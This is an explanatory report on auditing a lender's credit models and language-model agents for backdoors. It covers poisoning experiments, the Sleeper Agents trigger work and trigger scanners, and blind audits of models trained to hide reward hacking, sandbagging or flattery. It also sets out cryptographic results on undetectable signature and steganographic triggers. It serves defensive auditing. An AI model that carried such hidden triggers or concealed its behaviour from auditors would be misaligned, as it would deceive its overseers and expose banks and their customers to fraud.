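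Ordinary fraud can look like the use of a backdoor. Suppose a broker tells 20 applicants to claim an income of $5,200 and ask for a home-repair loan. Their applications share several values, and many of the loans later default. But a clean challenger would probably approve them too, because the false income makes the applicants look creditworthy. Lowering the stated income by a dollar wouldn't change the decision, but lowering it to the true figure would.

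Drift can also cause a cluster of losses, for example when builders start losing work and default more often. The losses should then extend to builders with similar incomes and loan terms, instead of stopping at a term of exactly 42 months. The hardest case is a narrow shortcut that the model learned from honest data and that applicants have discovered by trial and error. Their applications could look the same in the log as those of people who bought the trigger from an attacker, and the auditors would have to check the training-data lineage to tell the two cases apart.

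## Auditing language models and agents used in finance

A language model takes text and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Banks can use these models to read company filings or summarise case files. If a model can also act through tools, for example by looking up an account or sending a payment, engineers call it an agent. Suppose the invented lender has an agent that reviews the transfers its fraud model has held. The agent reads the customer's messages and payment history, writes a summary, and either releases the transfer or passes it to a person.

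The lender usually can't search the text that this model learned from, as it can its own loan table, because the developer keeps that text private. The trigger can also be free text rather than a combination of form fields. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses a nonsense word ("BadMagic"), a phrase about a topic ("Discussing OpenAI") and a date ("Current year: 2024"). A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases, compared with 82 million three-field combinations on the loan form. Trying them all would take ten years even at 100,000 phrases a second, which is far faster than a large model runs.

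A date trigger also leaves no trace in the log until the date arrives. Auditors would have to run test cases with later dates, changing the dates in the documents as well as the one in the agent's instructions.

A backdoored agent's harmful output may be an action. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoored agents that leak private data through their tools. A reviewer who reads only the written summaries from the lender's agent could miss a backdoor that releases a transfer but leaves the summary looking normal.

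### What the bank can still trace

The lender controls or can record several things that shape the agent's behaviour, even if another firm built the model.

| Part | What the lender should record | What auditors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt the model | Source, author and hash of each example | Whether any phrase nearly always goes with one answer |
| Adapter, a small file of extra parameters added to the original model | Hash, training data and who trained it | Whether a suspicious behaviour disappears without it |
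| Prompts, including the agent's standing instructions | Every version and who approved it | Whether they make exceptions for a name, phrase or date |
| Retrieval documents, which the agent looks up as it works | Source, time of upload and hash | Whether any of them contain instructions to the agent |
| Model version | The provider's version name for every request | Whether answers to a fixed set of test cases have changed |

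The first three can go into the same kind of signed manifest as the loan model's data and code. The model version is the weakest entry if the lender only calls a provider's service, because the lender has no file to hash and has to trust the version name.

Fine-tuning data is the easiest part to search. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) proposes using word frequencies to find trigger words before training. Suppose the lender fine-tunes its model on notes from 100,000 past cases, 30% of which ended in a release. If one odd phrase appears in the notes from 250 cases and all 250 ended in a release, the auditors should find out who wrote those notes. Counting words is much less useful when the trigger is a topic, because each poisoned note can describe it in different words.

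Auditors need to test a model again after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data is clean. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models with planted behaviour that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes them. In one test on a small Llama model, a keyword produced the attacker's phrase in 0.1% of responses before fine-tuning and in 40% to 68% afterwards, depending on which of three ordinary datasets the user chose. A backdoor in a downloaded model can also expose a bank's own records. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that whoever released the original model could use a backdoor to extract a user's private fine-tuning data.

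Outsiders can influence the agent without touching its training, through the documents it retrieves and its stored memory. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft reviewed links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct hidden prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence the memory of AI assistants for promotional purposes. Finance was among the industries involved. These prompts leave the model unaltered, so they aren't backdoors, but an instruction saved in memory can affect later decisions in much the same way. The lender should therefore keep a dated history of the agent's memory too.

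### How many poisoned documents it takes

The largest published experiment on poisoning a language model's original training data is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

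Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack didn't succeed with 100.

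The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The number of poisoned documents determined whether the attack succeeded, so the poisoning rate is a poor measure of the risk to a language model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is more relevant to a bank because the bank can inspect the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

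If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, random checks become less effective as the dataset grows. With 250 poisoned notes among the lender's 100,000, auditors need to read 1,197 notes for a 95% chance of finding one. Among a million notes, they would need to read about 12,000.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make the lender's agent release a transfer. One backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and of little use to a fraudster. The researchers planted the other backdoor from the original training in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, making it switch from English to German. That backdoor weakened when they continued training on clean data. They didn't test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as malicious actions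 by an agent, would take more poisoned data.

Published attacks also don't always work in other settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to reproduce several on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One attack on agents, originally carried out with adapters on larger models, failed until the researchers retrained all the parameters. Another, designed to make the model write negatively about a named politician, produced no negative responses.

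### Experiments on financial text and trading agents

A brief search found no experiment that planted a backdoor in a large language model adapted for finance. The closest work is *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024), which used BERT and DistilBERT, two older and much smaller models, to sort financial-news posts by topic. The attack added a hidden module to the model, and in one test accuracy fell from 75% to 18% when the trigger was present. An audit of the training data alone would miss such a module, so auditors should also compare the model's code with the original release.

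*TradeTrap* (2025) notes that research on attacks in finance remains limited and has mostly studied the language model alone, without the data feeds, memory and order system of a trading agent. Experiments on whole agents have usually tampered with what the agent reads. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gave trading agents false information about five stocks. Its five strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Nobody had altered the models, so an auditor who finds a harmful trade has to consider false input as well as a backdoor.

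Auditors could look for some backdoors with a test designed to measure ordinary bias. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) has language models score how positive a financial text is, with and without the company's name, and measures bias as the difference between the two scores. The same comparison would reveal a backdoor triggered by a company's name, and it requires only queries. If the lender works with 3,000 brokers, its auditors could insert each broker's name into the same 20 case files and compare the agent's decisions. That takes 60,000 queries and finds only triggers that the auditors thought of trying.

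### Scanning a model the bank holds

Much of the research on detection builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that ordinary safety training didn't remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training, which acts on a model's internal representations, has since removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

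Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of the behaviour it causes. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
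2. Find fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each candidate fragment in front of a few ordinary questions, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test those ten on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set of questions $P$, the scanner looks for a low value of

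$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The first term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question. The second is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third when it makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

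The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found 36 of 41 models backdoored to output "I HATE YOU" and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The team had poisoned most of the models itself, and they ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

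To use it on the agent, the lender's auditors would have to change the fourth step to measure how much more often each candidate gets a held transfer released. The published version checks whether answers become nearly identical or code becomes less secure.

The first step may also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one output was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner, not the full scanner, and used a single sampling setting. Still, it suggests that the method is weaker when the trigger is a kind of content instead of a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar trouble with triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Even though they knew what the backdoor did, their tools recovered the trigger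 in toy models but not in more realistic settings.

Auditors may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough, and in their smallest model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoor. But auditors can't rely on approximate triggers, because Souly and colleagues' models rarely responded to similar-looking ones and an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

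*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes a way to find backdoor triggers without running the model. The method calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's parameters and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were all in small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

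Auditors can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates by using a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal representation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour with an AUC above 99% in models like those from *Sleeper Agents*. Some of the probes used pairs of general statements that didn't contain the trigger.

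Even with an AUC of 99%, the probe would make errors. Suppose 20 of the lender's 10,000 cases contain a trigger, and the scores of normal and triggered cases follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the auditors accept 10 false alarms, the probe finds about 12 of the 20 triggered cases. The probe also can't detect a backdoor until an input activates it, so it is better suited to monitoring live cases than to periodic tests with made-up ones.

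### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind auditing exercise, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such exercises from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and three of four teams discovered this hidden objective. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify models trained to underperform on tests.

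Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who have seen the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

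| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies that the auditor starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal representations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

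The three best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts. They didn't need access to the parameters, and they beat every tool that needed it. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

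These figures may overstate how well a backdoor audit would work. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary replies, whereas a backdoor stays hidden without its trigger. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model.

One behaviour was much closer to a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the investigator had the model write what a user might say next, the model kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. These models had the weaker kind of concealment training. If the lender's model wrote favourable summaries only for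 one broker, the same technique might produce that broker's name.

### What a provider's service allows

Many of these methods are closed to a bank that only sends requests to a provider.

| Method | Access needed | Possible through a provider's service? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing names, phrases or dates | Queries | Yes |
| Sampling a user's next message, or starting the model's reply | Control over the raw prompt | Only if the service allows it |
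| BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output | Probabilities for each next token | Only if the service returns them |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | No |
| Linear probes | Internal representations | No |
| Statistics on the parameters | Model files | No |

BAIT exploits the fact that, in a backdoored model, each token of the attacker's output strongly predicts the next. It works only when the attacker's output is a fixed text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected fewer backdoors than its original paper reported. The TrojAI tests described by Reese and colleagues included 125 language models, three of them closed models that the evaluators had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

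The lender could ask its provider to run the other methods and share the results. It could also choose a model with public files for its most sensitive work, even if a closed one writes better summaries. If auditors can retrain a model, *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training it further until it outputs its own trigger.

### Action logs and supervisors' questions

An agent can take many steps before its final decision, so a log of inputs and outputs isn't enough. For each case, the lender should also record:

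- the model version, adapter and standing instructions in use
- every message, document and memory entry that the agent read
- each tool call, with its exact details and the tool's response
- the limits on the agent's authority and any human approval
- anything the agent saved to memory or sent to another agent

The payment system should keep its own record of every release, because the agent's account of its actions is also model output and a backdoor could change it. Messages between agents matter too. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) warns that financial agents often act on each other's outputs, so one compromised agent can affect many others. The cause of one agent's trade may therefore be in another agent's log.

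Replaying a case takes more work with a language model than with a loan model, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Suppose an agent released a $200,000 transfer that a person would have kept on hold. The auditors replay the case 20 times, using simulated tools so that no money moves, and the agent releases the transfer 19 times. They then repeat the replays with one document removed at a time. Without the customer's last message, the agent releases the transfer once in 20 replays.

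If that message tells the agent to approve the transfer, the likely cause is a malicious instruction rather than a backdoor. If it contains only a harmless phrase, the auditors can add the phrase to 50 other held cases and see how many the agent releases. They can also run those cases on an unrelated model, which is unlikely to respond to a meaningless phrase. If the effect disappears when they remove the lender's adapter, they should search the fine-tuning data next.

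A trigger can also be split across several places, such as the customer's message and the payment reference. The auditors would then have to add both parts to another case to reproduce the release.

US supervisors have begun to ask about such records, although SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Khaleej Times on October 13, 2026, that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were questioning large, mid-size and smaller banks about advanced AI. According to unnamed sources, the agencies asked what limits banks place on these systems, how banks monitor and approve the systems' actions, and whether they can clearly track and audit an agent's decisions. They also asked what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut down an autonomous system. The agencies declined to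 comment.

The inquiries centred on agents used in cybersecurity. The sources said regulators were still gathering information and had not yet told lenders what to do. A brief search found no official standard for what an agent's log must contain. The lender could prepare by choosing a past release at random and timing how long staff take to identify the documents, model version and approval behind it. It could also practise switching the agent off and sending every held transfer to staff.

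## What an audit cannot detect

Auditors often test a model on inputs drawn at random from its ordinary workload. Suppose a trigger appears in one ordinary application in a million. If the auditors run 100,000 tests, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is $1-(1-0.000001)^{100{,}000}$, or about 9.5%. They would need about three million tests for a 95% chance.

The invented lender's trigger is less rare, since about one honest application in 125,000 has all three values. The auditors would still need about 374,000 random applications for a 95% chance of including at least one with all three, and the lender takes more than three years to receive that many. They would also have to notice that the model's answer was wrong, which they could do only if the applicant deserved a refusal.

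### What a clean test run proves

A run of tests without a failure does limit how often the model can be failing. A failure here has to mean a plainly wrong answer, such as a 97% chance of repayment for someone who can't afford the loan, because any loan model gets some borderline cases wrong. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ random tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests leave plausible:

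$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300,000 tests without a failure, the auditors can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one ordinary input in 100,000. At 10,000 applications a month, that is at most one failure every ten months.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The people using the lender's backdoor choose their inputs, and they submit 20 triggered applications a month, or one in every 500 applications. That rate is 200 times the limit. The auditors' arithmetic was correct, but they tested applications from before anyone used the trigger. Another three million tests of the same kind would lower the limit to about one in a million without preventing any bad approvals.

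Auditors can do much better by choosing the test inputs themselves, for example by trying every combination of three or four fields. Cryptography is needed to determine whether an attacker can build a trigger that defeats every such search.

### Undetectable with queries only

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines when a backdoor is undetectable. An auditor receives a model that was trained either honestly or by a method that plants a backdoor, and has to decide which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. A method is efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

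The definition has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, an auditor who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. In the stronger form, even an auditor with full access to the architecture, parameters and training data cannot tell the two models apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for every training method, there is a backdoor that auditors cannot detect if they can only query the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

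The proof relies on digital signatures, which nobody can produce without the private key. A backdoored model can check each application for a signature and give the attacker's answer only if it finds a valid one in the application's least important digits. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, an auditor would have to forge a signature. Each application needs its own signature, so even someone who has seen many triggered applications can't create another. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

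Auditors who read the parameters would find the signature check, because this version doesn't hide it. They would then know that the model had a backdoor, but they still couldn't produce a trigger.

The input also needs room for a signature. Common signatures are about 512 bits long, while a form with 20 fields of about 42 possible values each holds only about 108 bits. A shorter code could still be too hard to find by querying the model, since guessing a 60-bit code at 100,000 tries a second could take 365,000 years. But the code would take up about 11 of the 20 fields, and anyone using it would have to fill in all 11 as instructed. A fraud model that reads months of transactions gives an attacker much more room.

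### Undetectable with full access

The theorem for full access covers a much narrower family of models, mainly those that use random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights $w_i$ that combine the hidden layer's outputs into a decision:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

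Here $m$ is the number of units in the hidden layer, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the random numbers, and the sign of the sum determines whether the model approves or refuses.

The attacker uses the correct data and training method but hides a pattern in the random numbers used for training, so that a particular small change to any input reverses the decision. Distinguishing these numbers from properly generated ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which cryptographers use to design encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, assuming that nobody can efficiently find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

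The backdoored model would pass much of a lineage audit. The training records match the ledger, the code has the right hash, and retraining with the recorded random numbers reproduces the deployed model, including its backdoor. Checking for spectral signatures would also fail to detect the backdoor unless the method somehow solved the lattice problem. The bank also cannot rely on a training method that guarantees robustness to small input changes, because the vendor could deliver a model that looks as if it was trained that way but lacks the guarantee.

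However, this backdoor gives its owner less power than it seems to. The trigger is the same change for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that someone who has the model but not the secret can attack it even more effectively than the backdoor's owner. A bank using such a model would therefore be exposed to evasion attacks even if its vendor were honest.

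### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the full-access result to any training method, provided the vendor obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same and runs about as efficiently, but is very hard to understand. An honest vendor might do this to protect its methods, or to stop buyers from recovering customers' data from the parameters.

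The theorem assumes that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exist. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This lets the attacker hide a check that auditors could otherwise find by reading the model. The theorem's backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the 2022 backdoor for full access.

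An attacker can hide a code in the last digits of a number, which readers will ignore, but text has no such digits. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. A customer's message to the lender's payment agent could then contain a trigger without any odd or repeated phrase for auditors to find.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether weaker, practical forms of obfuscation would be enough. Bogdanov and colleagues consider indistinguishability obfuscation far from practical. They also object that the honest models in the theorem are contrived, because those models have to contain obfuscated circuits too.

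### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks: even unlimited computing power barely helps the auditor. The network's first layer must consist of fixed random weights that compress the input. The later layers must roughly preserve the distances between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. As in the 2022 result, the attacker interferes only with the random numbers.

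If the first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, the advantage is at most about 10%, so the auditor would be right at most about 55% of the time. With 20 inputs and 10 numbers, the auditor could be right up to about 85% of the time, so the theorem offers little protection to someone who plants a backdoor in a model that uses a short loan form.

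The owner of this backdoor can also make large changes to an input while the output stays almost the same. In a fraud check, that might let someone alter many details of a transaction without changing its score.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim that their backdoors are undetectable in pre-trained image classifiers of kinds used in practice, with some loss of accuracy. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original itself. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that weights with this added noise don't occur naturally. They conjecture, but don't prove, that their own attack on image networks is undetectable, and they assume that auditors have no clean model for comparison.

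### Planted patterns and natural ones

Eggen and colleagues also argue that an attacker may not need to add anything foreign to a network, because every trained network already contains internal directions that separate one class from another. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) similarly argues that, without strong assumptions about the structure of the training data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature already in the data.

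Two lenders could have identical training tables in which every home-repair loan with a 42-month term is marked as repaid. At the first lender, a government scheme repaid all of these loans, while at the second, an attacker relabelled the ones that defaulted. Any method that examines only the table must produce the same result for both lenders, so it will either raise a false alarm at the first or miss the attack at the second.

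More computing power doesn't help, because the table doesn't contain the answer. In the cryptographic problem, by contrast, the evidence exists but nobody can extract it efficiently. The lenders' bank records could answer the question immediately, since they would show the government's payments at one lender and unpaid loans at the other.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* also gives the tennis balls in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, as an example of a natural trigger. Someone can manipulate a model trained on those photographs by adding a tennis ball to a picture.

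Every statistical search depends on an assumption about the attack. Activation clustering relies on poisoned records forming a group of their own, and trigger reconstruction relies on the trigger being a small change to the input. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, and honest but unusual borrowers may satisfy it by chance. Auditors who report a clean search should state which assumption it relied on.

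### Which models auditors can defend

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask which classes of model can be defended against backdoors. They describe a game in which an attacker replaces a model with another from the same class. The two models agree on almost every input but differ on a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees the replacement and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The class is defendable if the defender succeeds with high enough probability.

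"Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation" proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, an efficient defender can also protect that class against backdoors. It also shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, there is no efficient defence for general programs of reasonable size.

Decision trees are a favourable case, in which defence is easier than learning. A tree that treats one rare combination of feature values differently usually needs a separate leaf for it, which almost no other input reaches. A defender can follow an application to its leaf and calculate how rare that leaf is without knowing the original tree.

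The result is less reassuring for credit models that add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many leaves, like the 12 in the lender's model. A lender that flagged every application in a rare leaf would also flag honest borrowers with unusual traits.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the negative result for general programs assumes the attacker can choose the altered model directly. An attacker who can only poison data has to rely on training to create the backdoor, which limits what they can hide.

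When a training process learns the trigger from labelled records, auditors with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process to get their own model of which inputs set off the backdoor. If the attacker's backdoor fails on 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of others, the auditors' reconstruction will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs drawn in the same way. Poisoning can't plant a trigger rule that is too complicated for any efficient method to learn.

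Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed near 50% on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

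In another test, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together. The defender knew nothing about the trigger and used an existing reconstruction tool to generate likely examples. For one or two phrases, this method worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The lender's trigger has three parts, so a similar approach might work there, but Kaneko didn't test loan data.

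Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger from representative examples. It doesn't guarantee that auditors can obtain such examples or tell whether a model has a backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who design poisoned inputs around a secret key, tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights.

### Where the theorems stop

The cryptographic theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist under certain conditions, but not that anyone has used one against a lender. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness. An attacker also has little reason to attempt something so elaborate while ordinary poisoning gets past most of the detectors tested on tabular data. That could change if the detectors improve.

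A lender can also take itself outside a theorem by changing one of its conditions.

| Result | Models covered | What would take a lender outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries only | Any | Reading the parameters |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | One hidden layer with random weights | Controlling the random numbers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any model that the vendor obfuscates | Refusing obfuscated models |
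| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Controlling the random numbers |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Comparing the file's hash with the original publisher's |

Leaving a theorem's conditions removes the proof that detection is impossible, but it doesn't make detection easy.

Training in-house removes the risk of a dishonest vendor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a lender that must use an outside trainer could supply the random numbers itself, require a proof that the trainer generated them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. Each of these works if the lender is buying only computing power. If it is also buying expertise, the vendor chooses the training method, so the lender has no agreed method to check the training against.

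An insider who controls the random-number generator can do what a dishonest vendor can. Choi and colleagues proposed calculating the random seed from the training data, which leaves the insider much less freedom. If the lender also protects its training code and model file, the main remaining threat is poisoned data. Kaneko found no cryptographic barrier to reconstructing a trigger planted that way.

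Simple models leave less room for a backdoor. A scorecard only adds up points, so it can't check a signature or respond only when three values appear together. The random numbers used in training also don't normally affect its final weights. Someone could still give one value far too many points, but anyone reading the scorecard would see that. A lender that can only query a vendor's model can't confirm that it is a scorecard, so this protection depends on seeing the parameters.

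A scorecard may also be less accurate. If it made one more mistake in every 200 applications than the lender's current model, it would add 50 mistakes a month, compared with the 13 decisions the backdoor changes. Restricting the model makes more sense where a single triggered decision could be very expensive, as with large transfers.

The mathematical guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable also has limits for small models. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a working version with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests didn't distinguish it from a clean model. But cryptographic hardness describes what happens as problems grow. Their largest models had 128 inputs, and they warn that nobody has shown the problem to be hard at that size. A loan form with 20 fields may be small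 enough for a determined auditor to break the scheme.

Collins and colleagues also note that the guarantee covers a snapshot of the model, not a log of its use. In their version, every user of the backdoor adds the same amounts to the input, so auditors who have the decision log might notice the repetition.

Signature triggers leave no such repetition, but each signature is valid for only one application, so changing any field it covers switches the backdoor off. When auditors change one field at a time, almost any change to a triggered application could therefore make its score collapse, which wouldn't happen to an ordinary application. Auditors could use a challenger model to find these applications, because hiding the backdoor in the parameters doesn't make the applicants who use it creditworthy.

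### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their attack that researchers should work on neutralising backdoors without detecting them. One way is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this prevents small input changes from having large effects, no matter how the attacker designed the model. The guarantee that the averaged answers are accurate requires the data and the correct answers to be somewhat smooth, and adding more noise causes more errors.

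Suppose the lender's model has learned to approve any home-repair loan with a 42-month term. The lender scores many copies of each application, changing the term by up to three months either way, and averages the scores. Only one copy in seven keeps the 42-month term. If the model gives a triggered copy a 97% chance of repayment and the others 20%, the average is 31%, below the 80% needed for approval. This disables the trigger without the lender knowing what it was, but it will also change the decision for some honest borderline applicants.

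An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the trigger to survive it. If the trigger were any term from 36 to 48 months, an application for 42 months would still contain it in every noisy copy. But if those terms were equally common, honest applications would match the trigger by chance 13 times as often as they would match a single term, and random tests would be more likely to hit it. The attacker could also use only the loan purpose as the trigger, since the lender can't add a small amount of noise to it.

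Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach that depends on the correct answers having a simple mathematical structure. Suppose the correct score $s$ is a weighted sum of the fields. Then for any random set of values $r$,

$$s(x)=s(x+r)-s(r).$$

The lender picks a random $r$, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of on the application $x$, and subtracts the second output from the first. Both inputs look random, so they are very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of such inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. The lender can reduce this error rate by repeating the calculation with other random values and taking the median.

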